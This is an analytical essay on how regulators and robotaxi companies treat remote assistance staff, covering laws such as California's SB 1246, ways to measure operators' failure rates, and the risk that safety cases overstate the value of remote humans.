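Much of the political pressure has been about where remote staff work and what licenses they hold. Waymo told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey then found that half of Waymo's remote assistance workforce is overseas and needs only a local driver's license. None of the other six companies investigated used staff abroad. Of those six, only Motional had staff without a US license, a few people who could not get one because of a physical disability.

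The senator's office argues that a foreign license does not show knowledge of US road rules, and that overseas operations add delay and may be subject to foreign laws instead of US data-protection rules. The license argument is sensible, but it is hard to judge how much a license matters. School buses with stop arms are a North American practice, and someone who learned to drive in Manila may never have seen one. Yet the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan. A company could test every assistant on hundreds of school bus scenes and record the errors, which would add far more to a safety case than a license that tests general knowledge once.

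California's DMV rules do not prohibit Waymo's arrangement. They require assistants to hold a valid license but do not specify the issuing country, and companies must record where each license was issued.

### SB 1246

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1246 on September 30, 2026. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a license valid in California. The digest lists no such requirement for remote assistants. Waymo says it does not use remote drivers, so the law would not require it to move its staff in the Philippines.

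The bill was broader at first. California Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of the March version, lists requirements for remote assistants as well as drivers. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a bill tracker's summary, describes rules requiring assistants to be in the US and at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. The final digest has neither rule, so the summary probably reflects an earlier version. With all 3,000 of Waymo's cars in service, the one-to-three ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

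The law instead requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of concurrent remote sessions. Its effect depends on what counts as the maximum. In the earlier illustration of 3,000 vehicles and 70 operators, the fleet needed about 25 sessions at once on an ordinary day and 150 during a surge. If the maximum is the number of sessions the staff can handle, the company needs capacity for only 70 and would comply even while its queue kept growing during a surge. If it is the number of sessions the vehicles request, the company needs capacity for at least 150, but the rule still doesn't require enough operators to handle them.

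SB 1246 does more to address failures of remote help. Companies must immediately dispatch local technicians after a crash or when emergency services ask for them. In a fleetwide failure, they must tell local authorities where their vehicles are. They must also give the DMV quarterly data on immobilizations, obstructions, crashes and technicians' response times, and the DMV will publish summaries. These data could help a company show how quickly it clears a blocked road.

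The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A robotaxi that delayed an ambulance for 20 minutes would fall below that threshold, although the delay could seriously affect the patient.

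Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill replaced performance-based requirements with arbitrary prescriptions. The foundation favors lighter regulation and SFCTA, another critic of the bill, wanted stricter oversight, but both asked for performance-based rules. Their criticism is fair for remote staff, because a rule that drivers must be in the United States is easy to enforce but does not show that any of them can stop a car in time.

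### Germany, the EU and the UN

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, which amended its Road Traffic Act, requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can deactivate it and approve maneuvers. When the vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve within the rules, it stops, proposes a maneuver and waits for the supervisor to assess the proposal. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle if it signals the need, and contact any passengers when it has put itself into a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance sets the supervisor's qualifications, including technical training.

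German law requires a supervisor for the service to operate, but the supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the link fails. In Koopman's terms, the supervisor is a decider. As with the delivery robot at the curb, most of the safety credit belongs to the vehicle's ability to stop and wait.

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The remote operator is optional, and the regulation defines a "remote intervention operator" only where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. That person may perform certain tasks from outside the vehicle but may not drive it, and the automated system must continue driving. Authorities audit the safety concept, so a manufacturer could present its remote staff in it as a risk control. The regulation suggests an indicative limit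 of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which could serve as a target when claiming credit for remote staff, but it gives no value for the operator's reliability.

The UN working party on automated vehicles backed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service. A manufacturer that depended on remote staff would presumably have to justify doing so in the safety case.

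### US federal plans

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. The Legal 500 reports that in July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about what the agency called "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. NHTSA urged the developers to fix this and threatened enforcement, but set no response time.

In September, the US Department of Transportation published AV 5.0, a national strategy for automated vehicles. It creates no binding obligations, but it announces an early step toward performance standards for automated driving systems, which could eventually give safety cases a federal target to meet.

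A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in August would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and have NHTSA set minimum standards for how vehicles support emergency crews. Holland & Knight does not expect this Congress to act on it. Like California's phone rule, the bill concerns access to remote staff during an emergency, not how well they prevent one.

In the table, "silent" means that the rules neither give a figure for the remote operator's contribution nor say how to calculate one.

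| Regime | Role | Required response | Staffing rule | Safety case | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Licensed operator (duty) | Detect problems and respond to them | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Silent, but the self-driving test excludes reliance on immediate intervention |
| Japan | Specified automated operation supervisor (condition of the permit) | End the operation if monitoring fails; get help after a crash | Staffing forms part of the operation plan | Operation plan and vehicle approval instead | Silent |
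| California | Remote driver or assistant (condition of the permit) | Reach emergency services within 30 seconds; be able to stop the car | The company describes its method; communications capacity from July 2028 | Required, as a description | Silent, but the safety case may argue for it |
| Germany | Technical supervisor (duty) | Assess maneuvers, deactivate the vehicle, contact passengers | No fixed ratio | Safety concept | Silent |
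| EU | Remote intervention operator (optional) | Depends on the safety concept; no driving | None | Safety concept, which the authority audits | Silent, but the safety concept may argue for it |
| US federal | None | None | None | Not required | Silent |

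## What evidence would show that remote intervention works?

None of these regulators gives a figure for how often remote operators succeed, so a company that wants credit for them has to measure it. The success rate is the number of demands in which a remote operator prevented the harm, divided by all demands. The total has to include demands in which the machine sent no request and nobody in the control room knew anything was wrong.

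### Counting demands instead of requests

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots sends 100,000 requests for help in a year. The robots face 100 demands that year and request help in 60 of them. Operators prevent the harm in 54 of those 60. The other 99,940 requests are routine, and the operators answer all of them correctly.

| What the company counts | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
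| All requests | 99,994 | 100,000 | 99.99% |
| Demands with a request | 54 | 60 | 90% |
| All demands | 54 | 100 | 54% |

All three rates are correct, but only the third measures how much risk the operators remove. You can calculate the first rate from a log of answered requests and, with some work, the second, but not the third, because the log doesn't include the 40 demands without a request.

The company therefore has to look for demands elsewhere, such as in collision reports, traffic citations, complaints and recordings of ordinary trips. Calls from emergency crews may be another source. In many of the robotaxi incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses, crews had to get remote help or disable the car's automation themselves. If a firefighter noticed the problem before the car did, the firefighter's call may be the only record of the demand.

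Comparing two incomplete searches can also give an estimate of how many demands both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose complaints reveal 20 demands and a search of recordings reveals 50, with 10 appearing in both. The recordings caught half of the demands known from complaints, so if the two searches are independent, the recordings caught about half of all demands. The total is then about 100, and both searches missed about 40. If both searches tend to miss the same demands, these estimates are too low.

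Successes are hard to count because a prevented collision looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Interventions can also fail without causing harm, as when the Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus and nobody was hurt. The company needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for what counts as a demand for intervention. It could count every event in which the vehicle, left alone, would have passed within a meter of a pedestrian, entered a closed lane or passed a school bus with active signals.

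A success rate based on requests would also reward a company whose robots ask for help less often, which is the kind of pressure Koopman warns about. If the robots in the example stopped sending their 10 hardest requests, 5 of which operators had been getting right, the success rate on requests would rise from 90% to 98%, but the rate for all demands would fall from 54% to 49%.

### How many demands a test needs

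If operators fail with probability $p$, the chance that they succeed in $n$ independent demands in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $n = 29$, this is 4.7%, so operators who fail at least one time in ten would get through 29 demands without a failure less than 5% of the time. If a company's operators handle all 29 without a failure, it can claim with 95% confidence that their probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.1, the value that process plants normally use. To support a PFD below 0.01, it needs 299 demands without a failure. The table also shows the numbers for tests with a few failures.

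| Failures during the test | Demands needed to support a PFD below 0.1 | Demands needed to support a PFD below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The company has to choose the row before it starts. If it keeps adding demands until the result looks good, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Good operators will often fail the shortest test. A team with a true PFD of 0.05, half the limit, has only a 23% chance of handling 29 demands without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is just as strict, but a good team is more likely to pass it.

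Published trials of remote intervention can be much smaller than this. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), one experienced operator took remote control of a bolting robot in 20 trials and succeeded in 19. One failure in 20 is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 22%. The paper rightly presents the result as evidence that the method can work, not as a success rate for other operators. A failed attempt in that setting also leaves the robot safely stopped, whereas a failed intervention on a road may leave the vehicle in danger.

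### Why old or unrepresentative tests mislead

These numbers hold only if the test demands resemble real ones. Suppose operators fail 0.1% of the time in ordinary conditions and 50% of the time in storms, when many robots request help at once, and that a fifth of all demands occur in storms. The true probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.1. A company that tested only in ordinary conditions would have a 74% chance of handling 299 demands without a failure. It could then claim a PFD below 0.01, although the true value is about ten times as high.

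The test demands also have to be independent. If 10 operators each handle 30 demands, the 300 results provide less evidence than one result from each of 300 operators, because someone who misreads one dark scene will probably misread the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 results count as about 77 independent results, which supports a PFD below 0.04 at best. Showing everyone the same 30 scenes weakens the evidence further.

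Even good test results become outdated as the system changes. Correa-Jullian and colleagues point out that software and hardware updates can change how people and vehicles divide the work, and what tools and information operators have. An update that improves the vehicle can also raise the operators' probability of failure on demand (PFD), because the demands left to them are harder on average. Suppose a fleet faces 90 easy demands in a year, of which operators fail 2%, and 10 hard ones, of which they fail half. They fail 6.8 of 100 on average, a PFD of 0.068. New software then handles 80 of the easy demands by itself. The operators now face 10 easy demands and 10 hard ones and fail 5.2 of 20 on average, a PFD of 0.26.

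The fleet is safer, but a company that kept using the old probability of failure on demand (PFD) would expect 1.4 failures a year instead of 5.2. After each release, the company should check which kinds of demands still reach the operators and repeat the tests for those. It should also run new tests when it takes on a new vendor or redesigns a screen.

### Five sources of evidence

Real situations that require remote intervention are rare, and staging them on a public road could hurt someone, so a company will probably have to combine several kinds of evidence.

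| Source | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected in simulation | The whole intervention chain, including missed requests | Engineers can inject only the faults they think of |
| Staged requests to staff on duty | Waiting time and correct decisions under a real workload | The company creates the request, so detection goes untested |
| Incident review | What went wrong in real demands | It finds failures but few successes |
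| Counterfactual replay | The difference that the operator's answer made | Other road users' reactions are simulated |
| Human reliability models | Effects of conditions that tests did not cover | They do not measure the company's own staff |

Fault injection is the best way to count the cases where intervention is needed, including those that never lead to a request for help, because the engineers know about every fault they create. They could delete a cyclist from the robot's picture of the scene, freeze the video or mislabel a school bus, and then count how many of these faults lead to a request and how many the operator corrects. The robot has to run its real software, and the operator should not know which scenes contain a fault.

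Staged requests test whether operators answer in time during an ordinary shift, which a simulator session cannot test. The company would put a recorded scene into the live queue and connect it to a simulated vehicle, so that a wrong answer moves no real vehicle. But if one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the staged ones raise this to one in 50, operators will expect danger more often and probably look harder. The result then applies only while the company keeps testing at that rate.

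*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) offers a useful design for counterfactual replay. Participants supervised a simulated tracked robot that was exploring and sometimes got stuck. The robot replayed prerecorded actions, so every participant saw the same run until they intervened, which they could do once. The researchers recorded when each person stepped in and where they sent the robot, and could then simulate what followed. A robotaxi company could show 30 operators the same vehicle approaching a school bus, then simulate the outcome with each operator's answer and with no answer. Comparing the outcomes would show both the harm operators prevent and the harm they cause.

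Incident review has the opposite problem to a log of answered requests because it leaves out the successes. Waymo cars are known to have entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026, but the public record does not show how many times a car or a remote worker avoided one. A reviewer who saw only the entries would calculate a success rate of zero. Incidents are still a good check on the other sources. If a simulation estimates that the fleet will enter one closed construction zone a year and it enters 24, the simulation is wrong.

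Human reliability models like HEART can show which conditions to test, such as night shifts or time pressure. Correa-Jullian and colleagues adapt the factors used in these models to remote operators, but say the adapted factors are still hard to validate because few projects collect data on remote supervision. Data from drivers inside cars are a poor substitute. *What is worse than a back seat driver?* argues that the remote task is fundamentally different.

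### What the UCLA studies found

Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Los Angeles, mapped in detail how a driverless ride-hailing fleet and its remote staff can fail. They modeled the remote staff as a safety barrier in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, and named scarce operational data and restrictions on sharing company data as obstacles to such work.

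Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, extended the analysis to a hypothetical fleet of 100 to 300 Level 4 cars without safety drivers. Staff in an operations center monitor the cars continuously. They can send a car a waypoint or tell it to stop, but cannot drive it.

The method starts with a diagram of a trip that branches wherever something could work or fail. For example, it branches on whether the car responds properly to a problem and, if not, whether the operator sends the correct command. For a car on its way to a passenger, the branches end in a completed trip, a safe stop followed by the right procedures, a stranded car, a return to the depot, or, if the car and the operator both fail, a risk of collision.

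Fault trees work backward from a failure to its causes. For example, if the link is down and the car's self-diagnosis has not detected the fault, an operator may not realize that the car needs to stop. Even when the link works, the operator may misjudge the situation, not follow the procedure, or receive wrong information from the car. Two further methods are used to look for hazards in the tasks people and software share, including hazards that arise when no component breaks.

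This work identified 43 hazards and 912 ways they could come about. The published results concentrate on 20 scenarios involving remote operations. Ten of them have the highest of five risk levels, including an operator who doesn't detect that a car needs to stop and an operator who sends the wrong command. The study also ranks over 60 countermeasures, with managing organizational change, training and working conditions among the top priorities.

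The risk levels are the researchers' own, deliberately pessimistic judgments, and the study includes no measured probabilities. It therefore doesn't support any particular credit, but it shows which probabilities would need to be measured. Suppose the link fails in 5% of demands and the car misses a tenth of those failures, causing 0.5% of demands to fail. If operators also misjudge 5% of demands, make a procedural error in 3% and receive wrong information in 2%, the total chance of failure is about 10.1%, just too high for the credit that process plants give.

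The 20 scenarios are also a good starting list for tests, but a company would first have to adapt them to its own service. The hypothetical staff watch every car, for example, while Waymo's assistants only answer requests. To support a PFD below 0.1 for each scenario separately, the company would need 580 demands in total without a failure.

The same group has since presented a framework for deriving safety metrics for trucks, covering both safety drivers and remote operators (Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2026, in *Automated Vehicle Safety*). UC Davis' *Safety Metrics* gives takeover success rates and the frequency of unacknowledged alerts as examples. Both are worth collecting, and the second would count alerts that a log of answered requests would miss. But neither would include a truck that needed help and never raised an alert.

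### What outsiders can check

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. His office calls these figures critical for judging the safety risks, and argues that frequent help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy.

The refusal keeps outsiders from estimating the staff's workload, or how many chances they have to give a wrong answer. But disclosure alone would not show whether the staff reduce risk. In the delivery robot example, outsiders who knew about the 100,000 requests would still know nothing about the 40 demands in which the robots made no request. A car may rarely ask for help because it is very capable or because it is very overconfident.

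In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance program. The auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days observing operations. They confirmed that the program followed the AVSC's guidance on when and how to use remote assistance. A second audit examined how Waymo creates and manages the claims and evidence in its safety case.

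The site visit makes this better evidence than a company's own description, but Waymo's announcement gives no success rate, error rate or response time. The AVSC guidance is mainly about definitions and use cases, so a program could follow it and still often give wrong answers. Auditing how a company manages its safety case also doesn't test whether each claim in it is true. The San Francisco blackout and the wrong answer in Austin came within about two months of the announcement, but they don't show that the auditors made a mistake, because Waymo doesn't list surge capacity or the accuracy of answers among the things the auditors checked.

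Crash statistics measure the cars and the remote staff together. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports Waymo's claim that its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles, which Waymo attributes to its software. If remote staff prevented no such crashes, the software alone accounts for the 90% reduction. If they prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the reduction from software alone would have been 80%. If they caused some, it would have been more than 90%. Remote staff are unlikely to have made a large contribution because there is little time to act before most serious crashes, but the crash record can't rule it out.

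A controlled comparison would need many crashes. Suppose a company ran half of its fleet without remote staff, and the staff prevented 10% of crashes in the other half. The company would need about 1,500 crashes in the unsupported half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company should run that experiment on public roads, which is another reason to count demands in simulation.

Large fleets probably face enough real demands as well, but finding them is hard. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. If one ride in 10,000 included a demand, Waymo would have about 150 a month and could pass 299 in two months.

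### A minimum data set

Existing proposals for public reporting cover only part of what a reviewer needs. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* would let companies expand in stages based on measures such as collisions, obstructions of emergency crews, unplanned stops and vehicle retrievals. These measures describe the performance of the whole service, so a reviewer checking a claim about the remote operators could also ask for the following.

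| Data | What the reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The rule for what counts as a demand, with the date the company adopted it | Whether the company chose the rule after seeing the results |
| All known demands for each type of hazard, with and without a request | The denominator |
| How the company searched for demands without a request, and its estimate of those it missed | Whether the denominator is too small |
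| The outcome of each demand at every step of the intervention chain | Which step limits the success rate |
| What the vehicle would have done without an answer | Whether the operator prevented the harm or the vehicle did |
| Wrong answers and commands, including those that the vehicle rejected | The risk that operators add |
| The full distribution of response times, including the worst hours of the year | Whether the claim holds when many vehicles request help at once |
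| Every test, including failed and excluded ones, with the number of operators and whether they knew about it | Whether the tests were representative and independent |
| Software version, screen design, vendor and staffing at the time of each result | Which results still apply |

The reviewer should also choose some of the recorded trips to inspect, because a company that selects them could leave out trips containing demands it failed to find. A random sample would probably miss these trips too. If one trip in 25,000 included a demand without a request, a reviewer who watched 1,000 random trips would have about a 4% chance of seeing one. The reviewer should instead pick trips with hard braking, a police stop, a complaint or a person very close to the vehicle, and check whether the company counted every demand in them.

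## Does crediting remote humans make autonomous systems look safer than they are?

Crediting remote staff makes a system look safer than it is whenever they succeed less often than the company assumes. Koopman calls the safety case for remote assistance "fundamentally broken". His main complaint is that nobody answers for the assistants' mistakes, but there is also an objection about the numbers:

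1. Companies base the credit on how operators perform in good conditions.
2. Operators succeed less often in real emergencies.
3. The difference stays hidden, because harmful failures are rare and companies keep their data private.
4. The claimed risk is therefore too low, and companies put machines into service that miss their safety targets.

### A sevenfold error

Suppose a hazard would cause harm 0.00001 times an hour, or 10 times in a million hours, if nobody intervened. The company claims that its remote staff prevent 90% of these cases, which leaves 0.000001 an hour, or 1 in a million hours. In reality, the vehicle detects the need in 50% of cases, someone answers in time in 70% of those, and the answer is correct in 90% of the cases that remain. The success rate is

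$$0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.315$$

The staff prevent 31.5% of the harm, and 6.85 cases in a million hours remain, nearly seven times the claim.

The company may have measured its 90% honestly, but that figure covers only the last step, whether staff give the correct answer. If staff never gave a wrong answer, 6.5 cases in a million hours would still remain. That number would fall to 3.7 if the vehicle instead detected every need for help and staff accuracy stayed the same.

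With $P_c$ for the claimed success rate and $P_a$ for the actual one, the real risk exceeds the claimed risk by a factor of

$$\frac{1-P_a}{1-P_c}$$

With the same staff, a higher claimed success rate would therefore understate the risk by a larger factor. If the company had claimed 50%, the real risk would be 1.4 times the claimed risk, and if it had claimed 99%, about 69 times. Even a 10-point shortfall can double the risk, as when staff succeed 80% of the time instead of the claimed 90%.

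### How well the premises hold

Outsiders can't check how companies set the credit, because the companies rarely publish their safety cases. In letters to Senator Markey, Waymo said it judges its agents by correctness and handling time, and Motional said it tracks completed interactions and the time needed to connect and resolve a request. These measures cover what happens after a request, so they could be used to estimate the 90% in the example but not the 50%. Neither company says it uses them to calculate credit.

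Some of the credit given to remote humans could rest only on how they perform in good conditions. Waymo has a tool, which it describes as an additional safeguard, that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training, so any success rate for it would come from people who were expecting the task.

Safety engineers have made this kind of mistake before. After the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, companies used layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to assess the risk of overfilling storage tanks. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* found problems including poor data and inconsistent treatment of safeguards that depended on the initiating event. These companies had an established method, which robot fleets lack. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge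 the broader concern that people may build a safety case afterward to show only the favorable side of an analysis. They describe publishing Waymo's method as one way to counter this.

There is strong evidence that people in general do worse in emergencies, but little evidence about robotaxi staff. The wrong answers in Austin and at the red light in 2024 prove that operators make such errors, but don't show how often. A company could also credit a step that the car doesn't wait for. Waymo told the senator that it aims to get collision alerts to operators in about 100 milliseconds, but that its cars pull over after a collision with or without the operator's confirmation. If a car misjudged a collision, as Cruise's did, and didn't wait for the operator's confirmation, that confirmation would prevent nothing. But Waymo's cars evidently don't always pull over at once. When one hit a student, it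 stopped in its lane, and a remote agent later directed it to the curb.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often remote staff intervene, and some of their reasons are good. May Mobility argues that companies define these measures differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests isn't material, because its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers, and that competitors could learn from that number. But these reasons don't explain why a regulator should accept credit for remote operators without seeing their success rate, which a company could disclose in confidence. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that regards the controversy as overblown, points out that remote assistance is not new, but that doesn't show how often remote staff fail.

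Because harmful events are rare, the error is harder to notice in a small fleet than in a large one. Fifty robots that each work 12 hours a day accumulate about 219,000 hours a year. At the real rate in the example, they would cause 1.5 harmful events a year on average, with a 22% chance of none in a given year. A company that saw none might conclude that its claim was right. A fleet with 1,200 cars moving at any moment would cause about 72 events a year instead of the claimed 10 or 11, so the error would be obvious within months. But if the hazard were a thousand times rarer, as a fatal one might be, even the large fleet would probably go years without an event.

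### Counting the same people twice

A company can also overstate its safety by counting its remote staff twice, once in the fleet's collision record and again as a separate safeguard. Suppose a fleet with remote staff on duty has 2 collisions in a million hours. The company credits the staff with preventing 90% of collisions and reports a rate of 0.2 per million hours. But the 2 collisions happened despite the staff, so the real rate is still 2.

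Double counting makes the claimed risk ten times too low, however well or badly the staff perform. If they really do prevent 90% of collisions, the fleet would have had 20 without them, and the correct figure with them is still 2.

The company may credit a safeguard that was absent when it collected the record. For example, if it adds people who continuously watch cars on freeways, it can estimate how many of the 2 remaining collisions they would prevent. It would need new evidence for that estimate, because the collisions that the existing staff failed to prevent are probably hard to prevent.

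No public document shows a robotaxi company counting its remote agents' contribution to safety twice. In its letter to the senator, Waymo cites its low rate of serious crashes and calls requests for remote advice "a helpful safety redundancy", but it doesn't claim that the redundancy reduces risk below that rate. A reader who assumed so would be counting the agents twice, because the crash rate already reflects their help.

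### Who answers for a mistake

An inflated credit is more likely to survive if the company that set it doesn't bear the consequences. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* uses a thought experiment to explain how this could happen. A shuttle follows a fixed line, so the only driving left is stopping and going at traffic lights. A person on board with two pedals is clearly the driver. Koopman moves this person to a remote desk and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. The software then takes over most of the lights and connects the person only when it can't reliably identify the color. Finally, the company changes the person's title to "remote assistant" but nothing else. Pressing "go" at a red light still sends the shuttle into the intersection, but the company now says no person was driving.

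Koopman argues that this makes it harder for victims to obtain compensation. Negligence claims concern what people do, so if no person was driving, victims have to argue that the product was defective, a claim he describes as expensive and more likely to fail. Koopman, who says he is not a lawyer, goes further in his earlier essay. He imagines a death in Oklahoma after bad advice from a worker abroad. Oklahoma law holds the computer responsible for breaking traffic rules, and he concludes that nobody would be responsible. That may be true of his example, but the expense of bringing a claim is a more general problem than having no claim at all. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's moral responsibility by inserting technology into a decision.

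People with little control over an automated system can also take the blame when it fails, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology instead of the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

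*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes conditions that help decide who deserves credit and who deserves blame. To reduce a risk, a person needs causal power over the system or its effects, and enough knowledge of the risk and how to reduce it. A remote agent whose video doesn't show a school bus's lights lacks that knowledge, so the company can't fairly credit the agent in its safety case or blame the agent afterward. A company that claims its remote staff succeed 90% of the time is claiming that they have both the power and the knowledge, so it can't consistently argue after a crash that they only gave advice.

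Blaming remote agents for mistakes can also weaken the evidence for crediting them. Waymo told the senator that it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return. This protects road users, but it gives agents a reason not to report near misses. Waymo logs every interaction, so it doesn't rely only on agents' reports, but the logs won't record when an agent was unsure and guessed correctly. Aurora forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns, which should help it learn about such cases.

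The hazard in the example causes 6.85 harmful events per million hours regardless of who pays for them. Accountability matters because a company that has to pay for the difference between 1 and 6.85 events per million hours has a reason to look for it. Koopman prefers to hold the manufacturer responsible when its system accepts bad advice, which would put the cost on an organization that can change the system.

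### Judging the whole service

Companies can reply that the public cares about how many people get hurt, not whether the software or a remote operator prevented an injury. The collision record of a whole service includes collisions caused by late answers, lost connections and wrong commands, so there is no separate credit for remote operators to inflate. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes how the company applies twelve readiness criteria before major changes, such as a new city or vehicle, and then checks its predictions against data from operation.

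This is a strong reply for a large service that has run unchanged for a long time. It is weaker for a new service, which has no record, and for rare hazards, which a record may not contain. A record also reflects the staffing at the time it was collected. If a company halved its staff or doubled its fleet, it would have to estimate what the staff had contributed, and an inflated estimate would make the change look safer than it was. The reply is also an argument against crediting staff separately, since a company's record already includes their contribution.

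### Claiming no credit

A company that doesn't credit remote operators in its safety case can't overstate how much they reduce risk there. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if no remote operator answers, and Motional says it doesn't use remote assistance "as a failsafe". These claims are also easier to test than claims about how well people perform, because engineers can leave requests unanswered and see what the vehicle does.

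A company can depend on its remote staff without crediting them in its safety case. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The vehicle must still validate each approval, but if the company has limited that behavior for safety reasons, a person is helping to decide when the vehicle may exceed the limit. Other companies present remote operations as a safeguard without giving a figure for how much they reduce risk. Tesla describes temporary remote control of a car as a "redundancy measure", and Nuro describes several independent layers of protection that include the monitoring and auditing of remote assistance.

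A safety case that claims no credit for remote operators can also understate risk, because their wrong answers can still cause harm. Suppose a company correctly calculates that its cars alone would cause 1 harmful event in a million hours. Each car sends a request every two hours, and one answer in 100,000 causes harm that the car would otherwise have avoided. The answers add 5 events in a million hours, so the real risk is six times the claim, almost as large an error as in the example of inflated credit. Under the definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, effective oversight must reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those of the AI system.

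### Rewarding good remote support

If regulators gave no credit for remote staff, a company whose staff prevented 80% of a certain harm would get no more recognition than one whose staff prevented none. Companies would therefore have less reason to pay for better cameras, more staff or realistic drills. *When Stopping Fails* suggests good remote support could reduce the need for emergency crews to deal with stuck robotaxis.

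Companies have reasons besides safety credit to provide remote support, however. All seven companies in the senator's investigation built remote teams, although several say their vehicles are safe without them. A stuck car earns no money, and some laws require remote staff. These reasons mostly favor quick answers, but safety sometimes requires an operator to spend another 20 seconds checking under the car. Safety credit could reward that extra care, but so could a rule requiring companies to count the harm from wrong answers.

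### Three policies

The table applies three policies to the first example, in which the hazard would cause 10 harmful events per million hours without remote staff and actually causes 6.85 with them. Under the policy that requires evidence, the company tests its staff on representative demands, including ones the vehicle doesn't report, and claims only the success rate it can support with 95% confidence.

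| Policy | Claimed events in a million hours | Compared with the real 6.85 |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 10 | About 1.5 times too high |
| Credit capped at 90%, with the company claiming all of it | 1 | Nearly seven times too low |
| Credit proportional to evidence: 10 successes in 30 demands | 8.1 | Slightly too high |
| Credit proportional to evidence: 95 successes in 300 demands | 7.3 | Closer, and still too high |

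Giving no credit is the simplest policy and usually errs on the safe side, provided that the company counts remote operators' wrong answers. But it can keep a useful service off the road, and it leaves out people the vehicle may depend on. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), manufacturers' safety concepts and regulations require a qualified person outside the vehicle to provide support after it has reached a minimal risk condition. The paper examines whether better technology could replace that person and predicts that considerable uncertainty will remain. A safety case that ignored this person would not reflect a staffing cut that left stopped cars in the road for longer.

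Capping the credit given to a human operator limits the damage from a false claim but doesn't make the claim true. Process plants normally claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no lower than 0.1 for a human operator, and only after meeting strict conditions. A robot company that treated 0.1 as a standard allowance would make the error in the example.

Giving credit in proportion to the evidence produces the most accurate result. It also gives a reason to improve, since better staff and larger tests both earn more credit. Regulators already use parts of this approach. The European drone rules limit credit by the strength of the proof. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not accept credit in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for a layer that isn't independent, according to its laboratory (HSL, 2016). For credit that depends on operators, HSE wants a task analysis combined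 with an estimate of human error from a method such as HEART.

The policy is expensive, and the evidence can go out of date quickly. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026. A success rate measured in 2022 would mostly reflect requests that are now uncommon.

The company also controls most of the evidence, so the evidence could omit demands that the company never found. A cap on credit is therefore useful alongside proportional credit. If staff credited with preventing 90% of the harm turn out to prevent none, the real risk is ten times the claim, plus any harm they cause. If the company had claimed 99%, the real risk would be at least a hundred times the claim.
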